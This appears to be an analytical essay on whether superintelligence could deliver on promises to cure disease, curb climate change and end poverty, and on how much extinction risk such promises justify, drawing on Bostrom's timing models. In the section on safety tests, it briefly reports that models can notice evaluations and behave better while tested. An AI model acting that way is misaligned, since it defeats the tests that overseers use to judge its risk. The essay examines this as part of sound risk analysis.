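Suppose a drug programme takes ten years. Researchers spend three of them on thinking, which includes choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and interpreting results. They spend the other seven growing cells, dosing animals, recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they get better. If a superintelligence did all the thinking instantly, the programme would still take seven years, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. A superintelligence a thousand times cleverer would not shorten it further, because the experiments and trials would be the bottleneck.

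In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time and AI makes it *k* times faster,

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

As *k* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. To make the programme ten times faster, as Amodei predicts for biology as a whole, AI would have to remove nine of the ten years, including at least six in which thinking was not what held up the work.

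The formula describes a single drug, but a superintelligence could also run ten times as many seven-year programmes in parallel and produce ten times as many drugs. Amodei counts on much of this. It would make for a remarkable decade in medicine, though it would do little for people who will die within seven years. The trials would also need roughly ten times as many patients, unless each trial became smaller.

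Defenders of the promise reply that a superintelligence would shorten the other seven years too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists steps that AI might soon shorten or replace. It could predict whether a drug is toxic, so that developers need not test it on several animal species. It could choose doses more accurately and simulate some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. It could find early signs in the blood or brain that a drug is working, so that researchers need not wait for the disease to run its course. If these changes cut the seven years to one, the programme would be ten times faster.

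Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID within about nine months, a partial precedent for faster trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Drugs that worked very well would need fewer. But the vaccine trials were also quick because COVID was spreading fast, so enough of the tens of thousands of volunteers soon caught it to show whether the vaccines worked. Alzheimer's progresses more slowly. The main trial of lecanemab, which modestly slows the disease, followed about 1,800 patients for 18 months. A far better drug could be tested on fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for the untreated ones to get worse.

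Early signs that a treatment works would shorten that wait if doctors could trust them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in a large American trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. A superintelligence would presumably choose better signs, but regulators would still need to check this. The obvious way is to compare its predictions with the results of ordinary trials, which take years.

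A LessWrong commenter, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to calling the seven years fixed, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would find a way soon, or that a regulator would accept it. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues instead that human imperfections and existing laws hold things back more than Amodei thinks. Amodei's later essay comes closer to that view on drugs. It says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that without reform, a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm it.

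### Weak links in the economy

Economists have built the same idea into models of whole economies, where they call a bottleneck a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

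Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into an equation. Output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y<sub>i</sub>* of many different tasks, each with a weight *α<sub>i</sub>*:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1$$

The number *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When it is below one, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of the rest. Suppose *σ* is one half, the weights add up to one, and the economy starts with one unit of each task. If AI then supplies an infinite amount of the tasks that make up 2 per cent of the economy, output rises by only about 2 per cent. If those tasks make up 90 per cent, output rises tenfold. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, applied here to tasks instead of years.

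Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data and ran it forward twice. In the first run, AI continues the general pattern of past automation, and annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. Growth then accelerates without limit and incomes become infinite around 2060, a result that should not be read as a literal forecast. The paper is a preliminary version, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change.

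*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. Much depends on how long people keep doing some of the tasks, because in the Jones and Tonetti model growth explodes only once AI has taken over the last weak links. The model shows that AI could be superhuman at most tasks for decades while the economy grew at a fairly ordinary rate. It doesn't prove that superintelligence would achieve little, since a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, with good enough robots, could in principle take over all the weak links.

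Other models predict faster change. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar case about AI research. It cites estimates implying that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. That is a big assumption, and even if it held, superintelligence would arrive sooner but drug trials would take just as long.

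All these models also describe total output, which is a poor measure of whether a pressing problem has been solved. A vaccine that ended malaria would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, mostly of small children in poor countries, but would barely change the world's output at first. The weak links that hold back the whole economy may not be the ones that hold back efforts against malaria.

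### Mathematics

Mathematics has the fewest weak links. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and this tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate.

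The proof came at the end of six months of major results from OpenAI's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the AI resolved a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős in May and the much more famous Navier-Stokes problem in September. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once.

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The day after he published it, independent mathematicians announced that every step had passed several different checking programs, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the proof or wait seven years to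 have it checked.

Mathematics therefore does well on all four parts of the promise. The AI had the ability, though Alpöge helped. He guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Carrying out the work took computers and electricity, and sharing the result took a website.

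How much sooner the result came because of Claude is less clear, because another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had already shown colleagues a 900-page draft of a proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. Claude brought the result forward by months if the draft is correct, but may have done so by decades if it has a gap that nobody can fill. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

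Forecasters did no better. According to Williams, a group with strong records gave only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes, by the end of 2026. People were recently sure that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond an AI's ability, which is a reason to doubt similar certainty about a disease.

People do not yet fully understand the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value a proof partly for its new ideas, which they will have to extract from this one. This lack of understanding would matter less for a drug. Patients take aspirin without understanding how it works, and for about seventy years their doctors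 didn't understand it either.

### Disease

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. It predicts a smaller speedup in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

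Early results for AI-designed drugs fit that prediction fairly well. The first phase of human trials mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and the second looks for signs that it works. In *Drug Discovery Today*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the drugs discovered with AI that had completed each of these phases. In the first phase, 21 out of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second, 4 out of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate, although ten drugs are too few to conclude much from. AI seemed to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet clearly better than the usual methods at finding ones that treat a disease.

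Improving only the first phase of drug trials would raise the chance of approval modestly. An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52 per cent of drugs passed the first phase, 29 per cent of the remainder passed the second, 58 per cent the third and 91 per cent the final review. Together, these rates give a drug entering trials about an 8 per cent chance of approval. Raising the first rate to 85 per cent and leaving the others unchanged would increase that chance to about 13 per cent.

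The most closely watched example is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but groups that small can differ by chance, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

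Other results have been mixed. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two large phase-three trials. Its designers relied heavily on software, but much of that software simulated physics, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Earlier that year, Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its leading drug for a disease of blood vessels in the brain when longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. None of these drugs came from a superintelligence, so their failures can't show that one would fail, but they do show that it would have to improve on results in clinical trials.

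Amodei suggests that AI could make it possible to cut cancer death rates by 95 per cent or more within a decade. He observes that they have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and at that pace a 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years. He expects AI to fit at most a century of progress into a decade, and a century of such declines would cut the death rate by 87 per cent. The past decline is also due in large part to people giving up smoking. A superintelligence could invent better treatments much faster than human researchers do, but it isn't obvious how it would get smokers to quit ten times as fast.

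Amodei's claim that medicine has a better record than most technologies of getting into use once it exists is better supported, though that record is uneven. Since 2013 doctors have been able to cure hepatitis C with a few months of pills, and some countries pay less than $100 for a course. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people still had the disease in 2022, and most of them didn't know it. The main obstacle now is finding and treating them. Amodei allows for such problems when he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

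Superintelligence would probably do a great deal against disease, because a lack of ideas, as well as time, limits progress in biology. The second premise is plausible here if "solve" means large improvements over a decade or two, but much less plausible if it means curing everyone soon after the system is switched on.

### Climate change

People already know much more about how to stop climate change than about how to stop Alzheimer's. In 2022 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that measures costing no more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut global emissions to half their 2019 level or less by 2030. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that about 35 per cent of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market, which leaves 65 per cent for technologies that people can already buy.

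A superintelligence could help most with the 35 per cent, which includes cleaner ways to make steel and cement and fly aeroplanes. It could also make existing technologies cheaper, which Amodei expects to remove many objections to cutting emissions. Solar power supports his case. Its cost fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and countries with little interest in the climate began installing it because it was cheap.

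Solar panels became cheap, but connecting them to the grid was another bottleneck. In 2023 the IEA counted more than 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects waiting for a grid connection, about half of them at an advanced stage. Engineers know how to connect these projects, but they need permits, transformers and land for the cables. In the meantime, coal plants built ten years ago keep running.

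Estimates of how much AI could cut emissions are fairly modest compared with the promise. *Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) calculates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or roughly 5 per cent of emissions from energy, but adds that nothing currently ensures such wide use. *Green and intelligent* (Stern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, equal to between 6 and 9 per cent of the world's emissions in 2024.

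Both estimated savings are larger than the emissions expected from running AI. The IEA puts emissions from all data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, rising by 2035 to 300 million in its main scenario and 500 million in its highest. Stern and colleagues allow for an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. If the savings were achieved, AI would be good for the climate on balance. But companies are already building the data centres that will produce the emissions, while the savings depend on millions of people changing how they run grids, what they drive and what they eat. Joshi, whose eight sources included both documents, found that the evidence for many such savings was thin.

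Neither estimate is about superintelligence, which could do better than 9 per cent. It might design a fusion reactor that costs less than a coal plant, or a cheap way of taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Somebody would then have to build thousands of these reactors or carbon-removal plants. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so timing matters more here than in mathematics, where a proof is still valid if it comes late. If a perfect design arrived in 2035 but took twenty years to build, there would be another two decades of emissions to deal with.

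### Extreme poverty

People have long known one remedy for extreme poverty, which is to give poor people enough money to escape it. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, a line it raised from $2.15 in 2025. About 800 million people live below the new line, and researchers have recently estimated what it would cost to lift them above it with cash.

*What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's poor. It estimates that cutting the share of people in extreme poverty from 12 per cent to 1 per cent would cost about $170 billion a year for those countries, if the programme can't see exactly how poor each household is. For the whole world, the cost would be about 0.3 per cent of global output, or somewhat over $300 billion a year. Morgan Stanley expects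 investors to put roughly $3 trillion into data centres around the world by 2029, which would cover the global cost for about nine years.

The same study puts the cost at 5.5 times what it would be if every household's income were known and each household were paid exactly what it lacked, so perfect information would cut the $170 billion to about $31 billion. AI has already helped a little with identifying poor people. During the pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records to decide whom to send money, and researchers found that this missed fewer poor people than the geographical methods the government had considered. A superintelligence could do better, but it would still need data that nobody records, such as what subsistence farmers eat.

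Cash payments have to continue year after year, are hard to deliver in a war, and don't build roads or schools. Economic growth has lifted far more people out of poverty than aid has, and a superintelligence might increase growth by giving governments better advice. In Amodei's dream scenario of 20 per cent annual growth, half would come from better economic decisions. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth. Even the ten-year figure is slightly below China's present income, which Amodei writes the region would reach in 5 to 10 years.

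He also says it might not happen, because corruption and weak institutions keep countries poor, and he doubts that governments would or should hand their economic policy to an AI. Some governments have had good advice for a long time, and a finance minister who steals from the treasury already knows, without a superintelligence's advice, that this is bad for growth.

Superintelligence could also make the world so rich that ending extreme poverty would take a much smaller share of its income. If global output grew tenfold, the cost would fall from 0.3 per cent of output to 0.03 per cent. But 0.3 per cent is already very little, and growing richer hasn't made rich countries noticeably more generous. In 1970 the United Nations asked them to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. As a group they have never done so, and in 2024, when they were far richer, they gave 0.33 per cent. The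 second premise is weakest for extreme poverty, because ending it depends on people sharing their wealth, and making the owners of a superintelligence richer does not make them share.

### Whether a superintelligence would be useful in time

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* goes further and questions whether a superintelligence clever in every way would be much use on any of these problems. It circulated as a draft in 2025 and became a chapter of *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), a book on AI ethics edited by Frederik Flöther, Maria Fay and Christian Hugo Hoffmann. The draft describes human intelligence through abilities such as pursuing complex goals and cooperating, and later compares it with animal intelligence. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at different things, so intelligence has many dimensions. More of it isn't always better, because extra mental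 capacity uses energy and extra information takes time to sort.

The draft next considers a superintelligence at the upper limit of every dimension. Such a system might be able to solve any problem that has a solution, but the draft gives three reasons why it would not help us much. Nobody knows how to build it. It is even less clear how to get there from current AI. And it would need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change might arrive too late. A system that was useful on human timescales would have to be more limited, and able to tell relevant information from irrelevant. But its makers might limit it in a way that removed the ability needed to find the solution.

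The argument about time is flawed because telling relevant information from irrelevant is itself a dimension of intelligence, and perhaps the most useful one. A system at the upper limit of every dimension would be superb at it, and would have no reason to do vast calculations that a good mathematician would skip. The system the draft describes is closer to an enormous calculator. Bostrom's definition also doesn't require a maximum of anything. It requires only that a system be much smarter than the best humans, who manage to answer questions within a career.

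The results of 2026 also count against the draft's claims about current AI. It states that there is no good reason to assume that a system fluent in language could become creative in science, and no reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible. Since then, a language model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without an impractically long calculation. Tao and many others had expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas of mathematics.

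Some of the draft's doubts still hold. Williams points out that skill in mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as coding, so models that solve its hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. The 250,000 pages that Alpöge gave up on look very much like a failure to separate what matters from what doesn't. Mistakes are also harder to catch in the human world than in Lean, because nothing checks each step of a development plan before a government spends the money.

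The draft is most persuasive about coordination. Poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them requires very many people to act against their own short-term interests, and a cleverer plan doesn't remove that obstacle. But the draft's requirement that solutions be morally acceptable to all is too strict, since vaccination eradicated smallpox without ever being acceptable to everyone.

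It also overstates the danger of trying to build superintelligence when it warns that the attempt could end humanity through climate change. On the IEA's figures, data centres cause about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. These emissions do harm and are growing, but they are a small part of the climate problem.

A superintelligence might overcome the coordination problem directly, by persuading people to cooperate. Bostrom's definition includes social skill, so a superintelligence should be more persuasive than any politician. It might convince rich voters to pay for the cash transfers, or rival governments to sign a climate treaty and keep to it. But it could also use that skill to talk people into things that harm them.

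## How much risk the promise can justify

Building a superintelligence might kill everyone, including the people it was supposed to cure. The fifth premise of the argument from the promise is that the expected gain outweighs the losses, and extinction is the largest loss anyone has proposed. Whether the pursuit of superintelligence can be justified separately from the promise depends on how much of that risk the promise could justify, and on whether anything else could justify the risk if the promise were false.

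Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed answer. It compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. A healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette, but a heart patient will die soon without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

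The paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the harm of extinction is that about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the loss of the generations who would have followed does not add to it.

### Forty years against fourteen hundred

The simplest model in the paper offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, until an accident or something else killed them. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

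$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

That 97 per cent is the *break-even risk*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building superintelligence still raises expected benefit in a given model. Anyone who accepted it would have a 3 per cent chance of living for more than a millennium and a 97 per cent chance of dying at once. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6 per cent.

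The justifiable risk falls quickly if superintelligence adds fewer years of life. Bostrom calculates that a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Demographers estimate that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. By Bostrom's formula, a gain of three years would justify a risk of about 7 per cent. So the very high figures depend on ending ageing, a much larger promise than Altman's cancer cure.

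### How much doubt the case survives

The simple model also assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will certainly deliver the long lives. Suppose instead that it delivers them with probability *p* and otherwise leaves everyone with the 40 years they had. The break-even risk becomes

$$x < 1-\frac{40}{40+1360\,p}$$

The table shows the result for several values of *p*. Its last column applies a 3 per cent annual discount, which Bostrom uses in later models, so a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now. The figures for doubt follow from Bostrom's equations but are not his own.

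| Chance that the long lives arrive | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |

Without the discount, the case for building superintelligence holds even for someone who has a great deal of doubt about the promise. Someone who gives each of the promise's four parts an 80 per cent chance of being true, and so the whole a 41 per cent chance, would still accept a 93 per cent risk of killing everybody. Someone who gives the whole promise one chance in a hundred would accept a one-in-four risk.

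This could be a strength, since dying patients often try drugs that probably won't work, and they aren't being foolish. But the result depends heavily on how many years are promised. If the promise were a million years instead of 1,400, someone who gives it one chance in a thousand should accept a 96 per cent risk instead of 3 per cent, despite having learned nothing new about medicine or machines.

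A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint about the 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to answer people who claim that even modest AI risk must shorten our lives. His fuller models, he added, don't always favour an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years. Much of the reason is that they discount future years of life. At 3 per cent a year, life more than a thousand years from now is worth practically nothing today, and even immortality would justify a risk of only about 45 per cent. Doubt about the promise then matters far more, and someone who gives it one chance in a hundred of coming true should refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

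Many philosophers would reject the discount because they think a year of life matters equally whenever it comes. They could still hold that extra years are worth less to someone who already has hundreds. Bostrom allows for this too, observing that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

If the promise is certainly false, *p* is zero and so is the break-even risk. Building superintelligence would then need another justification, which fear of rivals could provide. Suppose a rival is going to build a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a more careful company could get there first with a 10 per cent chance. Building it first would halve the risk of extinction, even if the superintelligence cured no one. This justification doesn't depend on the promise, but it holds only if the rival would go ahead regardless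 and the race doesn't make both of them careless. Amodei concedes in his November 2026 essay that when Anthropic is ahead, this "also accelerates the field".

### When to launch

Companies and governments can also wait. Safety research may lower the risk in the meantime, but people keep dying. Bostrom combines the two effects in an equation for the years of life that an average person can expect if the launch happens at time *t*:

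$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-P_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it doesn't kill everyone, times the length of life afterwards. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1400 after it. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of catastrophe today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to launch is

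$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{P_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, a gain roughly equal to the loss from ordinary deaths during that year.

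In the model, long waits are best only when the risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. If it never improves, waiting achieves nothing, and launching immediately is best even at a 95 per cent risk, because that is still below the break-even point.

Doubt about the promise changes these dates a good deal. In the case where the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who is sure of the 1,400 years should wait eight months, someone who gives them a 10 per cent chance should wait nearly three years, and someone who gives them a 1 per cent chance should wait about thirteen years. A larger promise makes much less difference. Raising the 1,400 years to a million shortens the wait only from eight months to five, because a person has to survive the launch to live any of those years.

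The model's death rate is also too high, which makes waiting look worse than it is. At a rate of one in 40, about 200 million people would die in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are not yet old and will die later. With a death rate closer to the real one, the best wait in the same example would be about a decade, and the risk at launch would be roughly 6 to 8 per cent.

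Those 62 million deaths are the strongest argument against delay, but they amount to about three-quarters of 1 per cent of the people alive. So even someone who is certain that superintelligence would prevent all of them should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would prevent them should accept the delay for a reduction a tenth as large.

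### Fast to the harbour

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it, watch how it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" and builds a further model around it. In a typical version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

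In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 20 per cent when AGI arrives, the best pause before full deployment is about 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 10 per cent. If AGI is five years away and people can speed up its arrival, the best course is to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

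The advice is sensible if the windfall is real and the developer is able to pause. But Bostrom also writes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause was over, so it would need its rivals to pause as well. They would all have had less time to negotiate an agreement because they had hurried towards AGI.

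In a more elaborate version, developers use safety tests to decide when to launch. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time. Such tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They also work only if a dangerous system doesn't notice the test and behave better, which Coxon said models can now do.

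Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and make people less willing to stop later. It could move development into secret military projects or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. The pause could also become a permanent ban. A company that gives up some of its lead avoids most of these dangers, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban lasts longer but needs strong enforcement, which could become oppressive.

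One LessWrong reader objected that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms. That is fair, but anyone proposing a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. So does anyone proposing to hurry towards AGI and then pause, since that plan fails if the pause never happens. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

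### Who agreed to the operation

A heart patient risks only their own life, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill everyone else, including people who had never heard of the project. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that the comparison with heart surgery leaves this out. He thinks that requiring everyone on earth to consent would be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance to reach the age of 1,000.

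Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint, that Bostrom's analysis treated the patient's own preferences as irrelevant. Bostrom replied that patients presumably make the final decision, and that somebody can still work out the trade-offs to help them. He also expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't repair the analogy, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that would raise the patient's life expectancy.

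Häggström is also angry that Bostrom counts only people now alive. The choice is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Häggström accuses him of leaving himself room to deny responsibility by saying that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom does say that, and his preamble warns that the paper leaves out other important factors. In the LessWrong discussion, he compared the person-affecting view to one faction in a "moral parliament", whose wishes are worth knowing even if it shouldn't govern alone. His conclusion also says that the paper takes only this view, just before it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", but a hurried politician could easily remember the analogy and forget that it assumes this view.

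The best wait before launching superintelligence is much longer if people care even moderately about those who come after them. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6. The wait was at least four years in every case the reader tried, and at least 28 years if people would give up half their life expectancy.

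Bostrom argued in reply to other critics that voters and governments care much less about people who might exist in future millennia than about people alive now. He is probably right, but most people could still dislike extinction simply because they want their grandchildren to have children. Bostrom includes some love for relatives in the paper. He guesses that its effects roughly cancel out, because the old would wait for the sake of the young and the young would hurry for the sake of the old, but this reasoning applies only to relatives who have already been born.

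People alive today also have different amounts to gain. If a successful launch gave everyone 20 extra years, somebody with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent, while somebody with 60 years left should accept only up to 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, and that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

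That argument depends on the benefits being shared. Another LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years. The average person's life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000. The poor would then be risking their lives to benefit the people who need it least. Bostrom sets aside the question of who gets the benefits, so his paper can't show that hurrying would help the poor.

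The model also treats death as the worst possible result. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent, even if the promise were certain to come true if the launch succeeded.

Several readers rejected the choice between superintelligence now and superintelligence never. The timing models partly address this objection, since they allow for delay. Bostrom also considers the possibility that medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. But he doesn't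 estimate how likely this is. He told one reader that progress on ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, the promise of superintelligence will become a weaker reason to hurry, because people will already have some of the benefits it was supposed to bring.

### What extra wealth is worth

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who modelled weak links, has also studied how much existential risk faster growth could justify. In his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma", he imagines a planner who must decide how many years to run an AI before switching it off. In his main example, the AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year.

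The acceptable risk depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich. Jones starts from the estimate that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In his model, society should stop running the AI when that multiple reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk of extinction. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise about 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone died along the way. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, people who are already comfortable gain little from more income compared with what they would lose by dying. Society should then stop after four or five years, with incomes up by a little over half and a total risk of about 4 per cent.

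As Bostrom notes in his summary of the work, the planner should tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Longer life is valuable even to people who have everything else. The promise to cure disease can therefore justify much more existential risk than the promise to make everyone richer, at least for people who are already comfortable. Extra income is worth much more to someone living on less than $3 a day. But ending extreme poverty with cash would cost only about 0.3 per cent of global output, and it is hard to justify accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction to raise that amount.

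### Leaders who want to go more slowly

People can believe the promise without accepting Andreessen's view that any slowdown causes deaths. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) repeated the claim that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and then called for AI to improve more slowly. Amodei knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

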